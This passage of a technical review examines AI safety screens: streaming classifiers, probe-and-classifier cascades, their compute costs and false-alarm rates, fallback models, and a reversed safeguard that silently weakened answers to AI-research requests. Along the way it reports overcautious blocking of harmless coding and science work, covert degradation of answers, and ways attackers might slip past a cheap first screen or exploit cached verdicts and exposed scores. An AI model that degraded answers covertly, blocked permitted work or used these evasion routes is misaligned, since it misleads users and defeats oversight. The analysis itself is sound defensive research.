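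The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is harder to judge. On 569 examples containing such reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about two-thirds of cases. Late detection matters less if the service hides the reasoning, because the screen then has time to reach a verdict before users see any text.

Speed is less of a problem. The streaming screens that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took 97% as long as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed to produce a token, but less than 10% as long as the 70-billion version needed. A slow screen paired with a small, fast target therefore has almost no time to spare before it falls behind. Probes can also screen text during generation. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a streaming screen called SCM that typically uses one, though the operator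 has to train such a probe for a particular target.

### DoubtProbe and the trouble with small timing tests

*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of only 5% for a screen that does far more work than SelfDefend's. DoubtProbe has a model convert the request into a structured summary, rebuild the request from the summary alone, and compare the result with the original. If a jailbreak scatters a harmful request through program code, for example, some of the content tends to be lost in the rebuilding, and the mismatch triggers a block. A separate check judges whether the request itself is harmful.

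A verdict takes at least three model calls in a row, because the summary must exist before the rebuilding can start, and the rebuilding must finish before the comparison can start. DoubtProbe hides this delay by making the calls while the target model generates its answer. But its published procedure releases the answer only once the whole answer is complete, so the 5% is an increase in the time to the full answer. If each call took two seconds and the full answer took 20, the check would finish after six seconds and add nothing to the total. In a service that streams its answers, the same check would delay the first word from 0.4 seconds to six.

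The test itself was also very small. Yin and colleagues used five harmless prompts and five harmful ones, timed each three times after a warm-up, and sent one request at a time. That gives 15 timings per type of prompt, which is enough for a rough average but cannot show what happens to the slowest request in a hundred. The main results give a single ratio for each method:

| Method | Added time |
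|---|---|
| SelfDefend, direct instruction | 1.6% |
| DoubtProbe | 5.0% |
| SelfDefend, intent instruction | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33.1% |

Three calls in a row are unlikely to be faster than SelfDefend's single short one, so the gap between DoubtProbe and the intent instruction may be noise. The Llama Guard figure is not directly comparable either, because Yin and colleagues ran those models through a remote service and everything else on their own server.

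Sending one request at a time also removes queueing, the main cause of delay in a busy service. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from arrival to verdict is the processing time divided by (1 − u), where u is the share of time the server is busy. A screen that needs 250 milliseconds on an idle machine would take 500 milliseconds at 50% load and 2.5 seconds at 90%. Real servers process requests in batches, which changes the numbers, but waiting times still rise steeply near full capacity. If the screen and the target share hardware, the screen also slows the target down, which the formula for parallel checks leaves out.

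Averages can also hide the delay. Suppose a screen takes 250 milliseconds on 95% of requests and two seconds on the other 5%. Its average is about 340 milliseconds, below the target's 400, so a calculation from averages predicts no added delay, but one request in 20 takes an extra 1.6 seconds. An agent that calls the model 50 times in a row would hit two or three of these slow checks per task and lose about four seconds.

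### Slow cases and reasoning limits

None of these studies reports slowest-case delays for a busy service. A useful test would replay realistic traffic at increasing rates, with and without the screen, and record the time to the first visible word. It would report the median delay and the delays for the slowest 5% and 1% of requests, and include long requests, which take longer to process. It should also report harmless traffic separately, because averages over mostly harmful prompts, like those in the SelfDefend comparison, are a poor guide to the delays ordinary users would face.

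Reasoning screens raise a further problem because the request influences how much they write, and therefore how long they take. An operator can set a time limit, but then needs a rule for requests that reach it. If the system releases the answer when time runs out, an attacker can try to write a request so convoluted that the screen doesn't finish in time. If the system blocks the answer, people with long or complicated but harmless requests will suffer most. The system could instead act on a probe's verdict, which is ready almost at once but may be less accurate on these requests.

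Choosing a sensible time limit requires knowing how much each extra second of reasoning improves accuracy. The SelfDefend results suggest that this varies a lot between models, since writing a summary first made GPT-3.5 a much better screen and GPT-4 a somewhat worse one. A useful experiment would stop the same reasoning screen after, say, half a second, one second, three seconds and ten, force a verdict each time, and measure misses and false alarms on the same requests. Those requests should include some written to prolong the screen's reasoning.

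## What does it cost to check every message, and how far has the cost fallen?

In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that screening added 23.7% to the cost of running the target model. A year later the company put the figure at roughly 1%. Much of the fall came from using an expensive screen on only a small share of the traffic, which is selected by a probe that reuses the target model's own computation. But the 1% figure covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only a company that can read the target model's activations can use this method.

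### Where the 23.7% came from

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one screen for requests and another for answers, both fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. To estimate the cost, they sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, counted the tokens, and applied Anthropic's customer prices for each model. The resulting 23.7% is a ratio of prices, which may differ from the ratio of computation.

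The average request was 19,323 tokens long, presumably because it included the earlier conversation and any attached documents. The average answer was only 607 tokens. Requests therefore made up 97% of what the screens had to read. To see how this leads to a figure like 23.7%, suppose that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, and that the screens read at a quarter of the target's price:

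- target model: 19,323 + (5 × 607) = 22,358 units
- screens: (19,323 + 607) ÷ 4 = 4,983 units, or 22% of the target's cost

If the screens cost as much per token as the target, the same calculation gives 89%, consistent with Kramár and colleagues' warning that monitoring with a comparable model could double the bill. Reasoning would raise the total to 100%, because prompted screens that reasoned before their verdicts wrote about 480 extra tokens per exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample.

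A smaller screen would save money, but Sharma and colleagues found that robustness consistently improved with screen size.

OpenAI has reported overhead similar to Anthropic's. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* puts safety reasoning at up to 16% of total compute in some launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, the reasoning added up to about 19% to the compute used for everything else. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI's reasoning model also checks images and video.

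### From one screen to a cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems, each built to fix a problem with the one before:

| System | Relative cost of screening |
|---|---|
| Separate screens for requests and answers | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe, followed by a probe and classifier combined | 3.5 |

The 100 is the cost of a rebuilt version of the 2025 screens, not the cost of the target model. The last system therefore costs 3.5% as much as the old screens. If those added 23.7% to the target's cost, the new system would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. However, Opus 4.0 is more expensive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the same screen would add a smaller percentage to its cost. Some of the fall from 23.7% to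 1% may come from this change of target.

The exchange classifier increased the compute needed for screening by 50%. Cunningham and colleagues adopted it because attackers were getting past separate checks on requests and answers, and it roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious weaknesses. They attribute the increase to checking answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one. This is a surprisingly large effect if answers are only 3% of the tokens. Checking an answer in small batches as it appears probably takes much more compute per token than reading a finished request.

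The cascade brought the cost down again, because the expensive screen reads only what the cheap one escalates. The average cost per exchange is:

cost = c1 + e × c2

Here c1 and c2 are the costs of the cheap and expensive screens, and e is the share of exchanges that the cheap screen escalates. In Anthropic's cascade, the cheap screen cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting c2 to 1 gives 1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.433. The cheap screen accounts for 77% of this, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report.

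The formula predicts that the cascade will cut the cost 2.3-fold compared with running the expensive screen on every message, but the reported cost fell 5.4-fold, from 150 to 27.8. The formula leaves out the newer models and more efficient software introduced at the same time. Updating the expensive screen alone would have cut the cost threefold, so the larger part of the saving came from these updates rather than the cascade.

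The cheap screen accounted for 77% of the cost, so further savings had to come from there. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would only reduce the cost from 0.433 to 0.383, while making the cheap screen free would reduce it to 0.1.

### A cheap screen that costs almost nothing

A linear probe adds very little computation. For each token, the target model already computes thousands of activations in each layer, and the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate screening model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

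From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran its probe-based system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow deployment, recording verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Setting c1 to zero gives a cost of 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than 0.433, the same ratio as the reported fall from 27.8 to 3.5.

On stored attacks, a cascade with a probe outperformed the expensive screen alone while using a hundredth of the compute. The live system escalated 5.5% of messages, which uses about 18 times less compute than running that screen on everything. Its saving was smaller because it was more cautious about which messages to escalate.

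### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

Probes take little compute to run but are awkward to train for live use. Like other streaming screens, a live probe has to score unfinished text, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one both open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, ordinary training teaches the probe to score that lesson halfway between harmful and harmless.

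Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. One was to average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token cannot trigger a flag. If positive scores mean harm, and one token scores 8 while the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the text still counts as harmless. In live use they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

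The other change was to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. They gave each position a weight based on its averaged score z:

weight at position t = exp(z at t) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all positions

This is called softmax weighting, and it concentrates the penalty on the positions the probe scores as most harmful. For example, scores of −4, −4, −2 and 3 get weights of about 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.1%. If the exchange is harmful, the last score is right, and training barely penalises the low scores on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm and gets nearly all the penalty. This suits a live screen, where one flag is enough to stop an answer.

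The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used to train the classifiers. Either change improved the probe, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also helped, lowering the attack success rate to about 1.4%. The finished probe did better than the low-compute screen from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the high-compute one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

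A simpler probe had performed much worse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that their probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the target's size. They also retrained a copy of the target's last layer as a classifier, sharing all the earlier layers with the target. This did about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the target's size, with an illustrative overhead of about 4%. It could be a useful middle option where a probe is too weak.

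### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

In Anthropic's final system, the probe's score still counts after the probe escalates an exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A high classifier score can therefore outweigh a slightly negative probe score. For example, if the probe gives −1 and the classifier gives 3, the result is 0.8.

Averaging helps most when the two screens make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different screens ranked the same attacks, and found that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. This makes sense because the separate classifiers are both smaller than the target and must infer meaning from the text alone. The probe learned from the same kind of examples, but it uses the activations of the larger target model as it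 answers the request. Combining the probe with the compute-heavy classifier reduced attack success much more than combining two classifiers did. The researchers chose the best mixture using the test attacks themselves, which inflates the result, but an equal mixture did nearly as well.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence on a different task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations where a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as those seeking medical advice. Adding a one-billion-parameter text classifier improved the results, even though that classifier was worse than the probe. Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not once the researchers removed "emergency". It could also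 miss requests phrased in ethical language, such as those advocating "responsible money laundering".

The probe may still make the same errors as the target model. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR's rewording weakened the target's internal harm signal, which the probe also reads. An attack that removes this signal could fool both the target and the probe. The separate classifier might recognise such an attack, but in a cascade the message may never reach it.

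### What the cheap screen misses, the expensive one never sees

A cascade catches a harmful exchange only if both screens flag it:

P(caught) = P(cheap screen flags it) × P(expensive screen flags it, given that the cheap one did)

If the low-compute screen flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the high-compute screen flags 98% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Even a perfect high-compute screen would raise this only to 95%. The operator therefore has to set the low-compute screen's threshold low and accept many false alarms, which use some computation but do not block anyone.

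A probe that uses almost no compute makes it practical to escalate more exchanges. Suppose that lowering its threshold raises the share of harmful exchanges it flags from 95% to 99%, and the share of all exchanges it escalates from 5% to 20%. Screening then takes four times as much compute, but still only a fifth of what running the compute-heavy screen on every exchange would take.

McKenzie and colleagues' results show why a probe is better suited to escalating conversations than to blocking them. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language model. It did much better at false alarm rates of 20–40%, which are too high for blocking users but may be tolerable for a filter. Their cascades matched the language-model monitors at a half to a third of the cost. This saving is much smaller than Anthropic's, partly because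 the cascades escalated around 40% of conversations. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the filter could discard far fewer than it would in ordinary traffic.

On fixed test data, a cascade can outperform its stronger, more compute-intensive screen used alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this happen, and suggest that the weaker first screen was removing more of the second screen's false alarms than of its correct detections. They warn that the advantage may disappear under attack, because someone who finds a reliable way past the first screen never faces the second. They had not tested their probes against people trying to do this.

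The first screen can look for a topic instead of harm. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find relevant content, which a larger reasoning model then reviews. Recognising that a message is about biology should be easier than recognising a disguised weapons request, so this kind of filter may miss less. But it also escalates harmless messages, such as biology homework. Google's cascade for Gemini instead uses a language model only where the probe is uncertain, which costs about one fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash for everything.

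### The bill depends on the traffic

A cascade with a nearly free probe costs about e × c2, so its cost rises in proportion to the escalation rate. Anthropic's 5.5% escalation rate is an average over Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A biology laboratory might trigger escalation on half of its requests, which would make them about nine times as expensive to screen as average traffic. An attacker could also raise the cost by sending many harmless messages that look suspicious.

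The formula also assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length, but a longer conversation has more chances to trigger the probe and takes more compute to check when it does. If the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalates contain 15% of the tokens, the real cost is closer to 0.15.

Covering more subjects would probably raise the cost. Probes for cybercrime or fraud would add almost nothing in themselves, but each would escalate its own share of the traffic. Ten subjects at 5.5% each could mean escalating up to 55% of exchanges, though overlap between them would reduce this. Cybersecurity may be especially expensive because legitimate and malicious requests look so similar. An operator considering a broad screen needs to know the escalation rate for each subject, the overlap, and the share of tokens involved, which would be more useful than another single percentage.

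### Very cheap text classifiers

Screens that read only text can also be very cheap to run. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that run on ordinary processors with small neural models that run on GPUs, the specialised chips used for language models. The cheapest to run was a support vector machine (SVM), a decades-old type of classifier, which relied mainly on how often particular words and short phrases occurred. Another, LightGBM, used the same kind of information but combined many small decision trees.

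They tested each screen in three ways. The familiar test used new prompts from the same nine collections as the training data. For the unfamiliar test, they trained each screen on four of the collections and tested it on the other five. For the garbled test, they added misspellings, invisible characters and substitutions such as "3" for "e" to the familiar prompts.

| Screen | Cost per million requests | Accuracy, familiar | Attacks caught, unfamiliar | Accuracy, garbled |
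|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | $0.17 | 96% | 27% | 90% |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 97% | 26% | 95% |
| Mamba-130M | $6.80 | 96% | 98% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 96% | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B | $13.54 | 97% | 67% | 73% |

There was little reason to use anything more than the SVM on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it missed almost three-quarters of the attacks because it had learned the vocabulary of its training collections. Collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of plainly worded harmful requests, so the target model might have refused many of these prompts anyway. Still, the result suggests that the SVM had learned what jailbreaks in its training data looked like rather than what makes a request harmful.

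The high score of Mamba-130M, a small language model, may overstate how well it solves the problem. The unfamiliar test contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, and the published precision implies that Mamba wrongly flagged about 41 of those 100. The attacks may also not have been new to Mamba, because Majhi and colleagues used a single trained version across their tests, and its training data seem to have included the mixture of all nine collections. When they trained Gemma on that mixture, its F1 score on the same test rose from 80 to nearly 100.

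The prices are also rough. The researchers multiplied the time per request by the hourly rent of a machine, but they timed the screens on a 32-core server and a high-end GPU and used the rents of smaller machines. They also processed one request at a time, which wastes much of a GPU's capacity. The SVM is certainly much cheaper than Gemma, but the 80-fold difference in the table is imprecise.

Their cascade, GuardChain, provides the clearest measurement of how many attacks a weak first check can miss. It applies a list of suspicious text patterns, then LightGBM, and sends a prompt to Mamba only if LightGBM's score is between 0.35 and 0.65. On the unfamiliar test, LightGBM confidently scored 72% of the attacks as harmless, so they never reached Mamba. The full cascade caught only about 40% of attacks, whereas Mamba alone caught 98%.

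Even on familiar prompts, GuardChain did worse than LightGBM alone, with an F1 score of 91 compared with 97. The pattern list caused the drop, because it could decide on a prompt before a better screen had checked it. Anthropic's design avoids part of this problem. Its probe cannot block an exchange without the classifier's involvement, though it can still wrongly let one through.

### What can be stored and reused

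A screen can reuse the computation for text it has already processed, which is called prompt caching. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two inputs that begin with exactly the same text have the same activations for that shared prefix. The system can store these activations and start work at the first new token. Apart from tiny rounding differences, this does not change the verdict.

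Caching can greatly reduce the number of tokens a screen processes. Suppose a conversation has ten messages, each adding 1,000 tokens, and the screen checks the whole conversation after each one. Without caching, it processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens. With caching, it processes 10,000. Caching also makes exchange classifiers practical, since they would otherwise have to reprocess the request for each new piece of the answer. Sharma and colleagues assumed that, with caching, long screening instructions would add almost no computation, so that a prompt with 32 worked examples would need no more than one with none.

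Caching only works for an exact prefix, so an operator who puts the date or a customer's name before a long screening instruction loses the benefit for everything after it. Putting the instruction first lets every request share it, but Phute and colleagues found that Llama 2 raised far fewer false alarms when the question came after the text. With the question last, the screen can still cache the conversation and only has to process the question again.

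Putting the question last also allows self-screening with very little extra computation. The target has already processed the request to answer it, so the system can add a question to a copy of that stored computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this with a question of about 100 words on biological weapons, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question. They give an illustrative overhead of 3%. The original SelfDefend roughly doubled the cost by running a second copy of the model on every request. Most of that extra cost would disappear if the second copy shared the target's computation in this way.

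Wu and colleagues suggested caching verdicts to reduce SelfDefend's overhead. Reusing a verdict is safe if everything the screen would read is identical and the screen has not changed. A matching request is not enough for an exchange classifier, which also reads the response, because the target model may answer differently the second time.

To save much more than this, a system would have to reuse verdicts for requests that are similar but not identical. "How do I stop someone tracking my phone?" and "How do I track someone's phone without them knowing?" share most of their words and their topic, but deserve different verdicts. Attackers could exploit this reuse, and mistakes would spread, since one false alarm would block everyone who asked something similar.

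The potential saving no longer seems worth this risk. If 30% of requests could reuse a verdict, the saving would be about seven percentage points for a screen that adds 24% to the target's cost, and 0.3 points for one that adds 1%. Reusing verdicts might still make sense for an operator that has to use an expensive screen, but the operator should first replay real traffic, compare each reused verdict with a fresh one, and let red-teamers try to exploit the matching rule.

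### Who cannot use a probe

A company that uses a closed model through an API can send it text and receive text back, but normally has no access to the model's activations. It therefore cannot train a probe on them, even if the probe would take little compute to run. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can train a probe, but has to train a new one when it changes models, because different models represent the same text with different activations.

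Customers of closed models can still build a cascade from screens that read text. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* is a freely downloadable reasoning model that classifies text according to a policy the operator writes. Checking every message with it would be expensive, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can perform better. It might be more sensible to check all traffic with a small trained classifier and use the reasoning model only for doubtful cases.

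How much these customers lose depends on how good their probe would have been. If it would only have matched a classifier 2% of the target model's size, they could replace it with a small text classifier at modest expense. But the newer probe nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which would cost far more to run on every message. These customers also lose the benefit of combining two screens that make different mistakes, though using classifiers from unrelated model families might recover some of it.

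A provider could close the gap by returning a probe's score with each answer, without revealing the activations. Customers could then choose their own thresholds and decide what to escalate. But an attacker with an ordinary account would see the same scores and could use them to learn which rewordings make a harmful request look safe.

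## How many harmless requests are stopped, and what should happen to them?

Anthropic's production screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flags about one request in 2,000. The company's newest models have screens for many more subjects, and at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they intervened in up to 5% of sessions. Most of the people affected were probably doing nothing harmful. Harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate screen flags mostly harmless ones, and Anthropic also chose to flag many requests it expected to be harmless. An operator can reduce the disruption by passing flagged requests to a weaker model or by giving verified professionals freer access, though both approaches have problems.

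### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A screen that catches 95% of harmful requests and has a false alarm rate of 0.05% produces:

- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. Catching more harmful requests would hardly help, since even if the screen caught all 100, only 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

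The same screen would look almost flawless in a typical experiment. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, it would correctly flag 475 of the harmful ones and probably none of the harmless ones.

A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user. If every flag in the example came from a different person, an operator who suspended all the flagged accounts would suspend about 53 innocent people for each guilty one. Blocking the request is easier to justify, because it disrupts the user less than a suspension would, and letting a harmful request through could be very serious.

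The average also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. If 1% of requests concern chemistry or biology, and all the false alarms fall among them, the false alarm rate on those subjects is 100 times the average, or 5%. A chemist who sends 40 such requests a day would get about two false alarms daily, while most other users would never see one.

### What the published rates measure

Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates on Anthropic's real traffic for several systems that screen for the same four kinds of weapon. These rates include correct flags, but if harmful requests are as rare as in the example, they nearly equal the false alarm rates.

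| System | Requests refused | Refusals per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 screens | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 screens | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | 5,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the production system with the original screens shows a nearly eightfold fall. But more than 90% of that fall had already appeared in the rebuilt version, which had no exchange classifier, cascade or probe.

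The smaller differences are hard to interpret. The researchers set the thresholds of the rebuilt screens and the single-exchange classifier so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, one refused almost twice as many requests as the other. Differences in the traffic may explain some of this gap, but it suggests that a false alarm rate measured on public data is only a rough guide to the rate an operator's own users will see.

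The production system refuses about 40% more requests than the cascade of two classifiers, possibly in part because its probe tends to flag harmless science. The increase seems acceptable, since red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in this system than in any other they tested.

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. Suppose a screen intervenes in five out of 100 sessions, each with 50 requests. It has flagged 0.1% of all requests if it flagged one in each of those five sessions, and 5% if it flagged every request in them.

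Fable 5's screens also covered a much broader range of subjects: cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and competitors' attempts to copy the model through distillation. Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them.

Companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same unit and covered the same subject areas. For each area, a company could publish the share of requests flagged, the share of users affected, and the share of a random sample of flags that human reviewers judged harmless. The share of users affected would show whether many people have occasional trouble or a few have constant trouble.

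### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its screens to flag some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In the earlier example, this means choosing the threshold that blocks the pharmacy student's question about lethal doses to catch the disguised request for a nerve agent.

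This can be sensible even when nearly every flag is wrong. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and C the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is the better choice when the expected cost of answering is higher:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

If answering a harmful request does 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the operator should refuse anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If a fallback model's answer does the user only a tenth as much harm as a refusal, and gives an attacker no useful help, the cut-off falls to about 0.001%. A gentler response therefore justifies flagging more requests. But nobody can measure these harms precisely, and a screen's score may not be a reliable probability.

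The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. Many attacks only get a model to do slightly more than the screen would normally allow. With a wide margin, the extra behaviour is likely to be fairly harmless, such as finding a simple bug, and more dangerous requests remain blocked.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and the classifier that followed the model's temporary withdrawal in June 2026 flagged even more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged that this would frustrate users, but preferred it to withholding the model's other abilities. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic illustrates the margin only with diagrams and gives no figures for how many misses a wider margin prevents, so outsiders cannot judge whether it needs to be this wide. A graph of misses against false alarms at different thresholds would help,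 even if only independent evaluators could see it.

### What the text of a request cannot show

Many cybersecurity skills are dual use, meaning that both attackers and defenders need them. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber screens were meant to distinguish. In those categories, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

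| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid, hiding malware from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
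| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The boundaries are partly a policy choice. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading security software, but it blocks these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders. The limit on help with finding flaws depends on what other models can do, so it has to change as those models improve.

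High-risk dual use is the hardest category for a screen. Anthropic observes that the difference between legitimate and harmful work in this category depends on who is doing it and what authorisation they have. Suppose 100 people send the same request, "Find a way to log in to this server without a password", and 99 of them have the owner's permission. A screen that reads only the request must either block the 99 or help the intruder. More training cannot solve this, because the text is identical. Mentioning permission in the request would not settle it either, because the intruder could make the same claim.

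In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) recalls that people responding to a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that guardrails could not distinguish them from attackers.

Legitimate biology research can also look dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous work look like ordinary research.

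These categories also affect what counts as a false alarm. If a screen blocks an authorised penetration tester, it is working as Anthropic intended, so the company may not count the block as a mistake, though the tester probably would. Published false-positive figures may therefore leave out some of the people whom the screens affect most.

### Refusing, or answering with a weaker model

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it, but this denies help to legitimate users as well as attackers. Anthropic argues that falling back to a different model is "a far better experience", and its system tells users when this happens. Customers can instead choose to have flagged requests refused, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*.

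The fallback model should be as capable as possible without being dangerous in the subject that triggered the flag, so the best choice can vary by subject. In November 2026, Anthropic's fallback was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 for biology, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

Fallback still leaves users with somewhat worse results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. paddo blames the whole gap on false alarms, noting that the 66 tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity.

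The size of the gap is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened, so at least some of it is probably real. Anthropic describes these safeguards as "earlier, less precise", which suggests that those in place at release may have affected users less.

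In some settings, an intervention ends the task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* notes that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. One false alarm near the end of a long task could waste hours of work.

Users may also mistake frequent fallback for a worse model. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought its abilities had declined. According to paddo, an outside benchmark showed that the model was unchanged but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

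The weaker model may also be easier to attack, which is a more serious concern. paddo quotes tests from the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities and safeguards, in which attackers targeted the model while it worked as an agent. In the test with the strongest attacker, the system sent 64% of requests to the fallback model, whose answers accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 times in that test.

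This does not show that Fable would have resisted all the attacks, because the screen had sent the most suspicious requests elsewhere. The system card also reports that fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 alone would have refused. In those cases, the screen correctly flags a suspicious request, but the user gets more help than they would have without the screen.

One possible remedy is to return the target model's own refusal when it gives one, and use the fallback only for requests that the target would have answered. This should add little delay when the target is already preparing an answer in parallel with the screen. It is worth testing on both attacks and harmless requests, since the target can also refuse by mistake.

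### Hidden safeguards and their reversal

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that users could not see. If Claude detected a request aimed at developing frontier language models, it would give a less effective answer without saying so. Anthropic said it was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

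The effect on the organisations concerned could have been large, even though those numbers are small. If these organisations accounted for 1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 3% of the answers they received.

Researchers objected strongly. The developer Simon Willison (2026) called the justification "pretty science-fiction" and criticised the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

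Two days after the launch, Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting such requests at all.

Anthropic explained its original decision by saying that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said hidden safeguards can be narrower, which allowed it to release the model quickly with "very few false positives". This advantage is real, because attackers learn from every visible refusal that a particular wording failed, and a screen that has to withstand repeated attempts may need a wider safety margin. By this reasoning, making the safeguard visible probably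 increased the number of false alarms.

But a hidden false alarm does more harm to the person who receives it. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the idea was bad, the model was weak or a safeguard intervened. They may abandon a good experiment or build on a deliberately weakened design, and they have no reason to complain or try another model. Nobody outside the company can check the false alarm rate. Once people know that hidden safeguards exist, they may also doubt answers that no safeguard altered.

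The system can notify the user that a safeguard intervened and name the general subject without revealing the score or the words that triggered it. An attacker still learns that the attempt failed, but gets less help improving it.

### How far the false alarms have fallen

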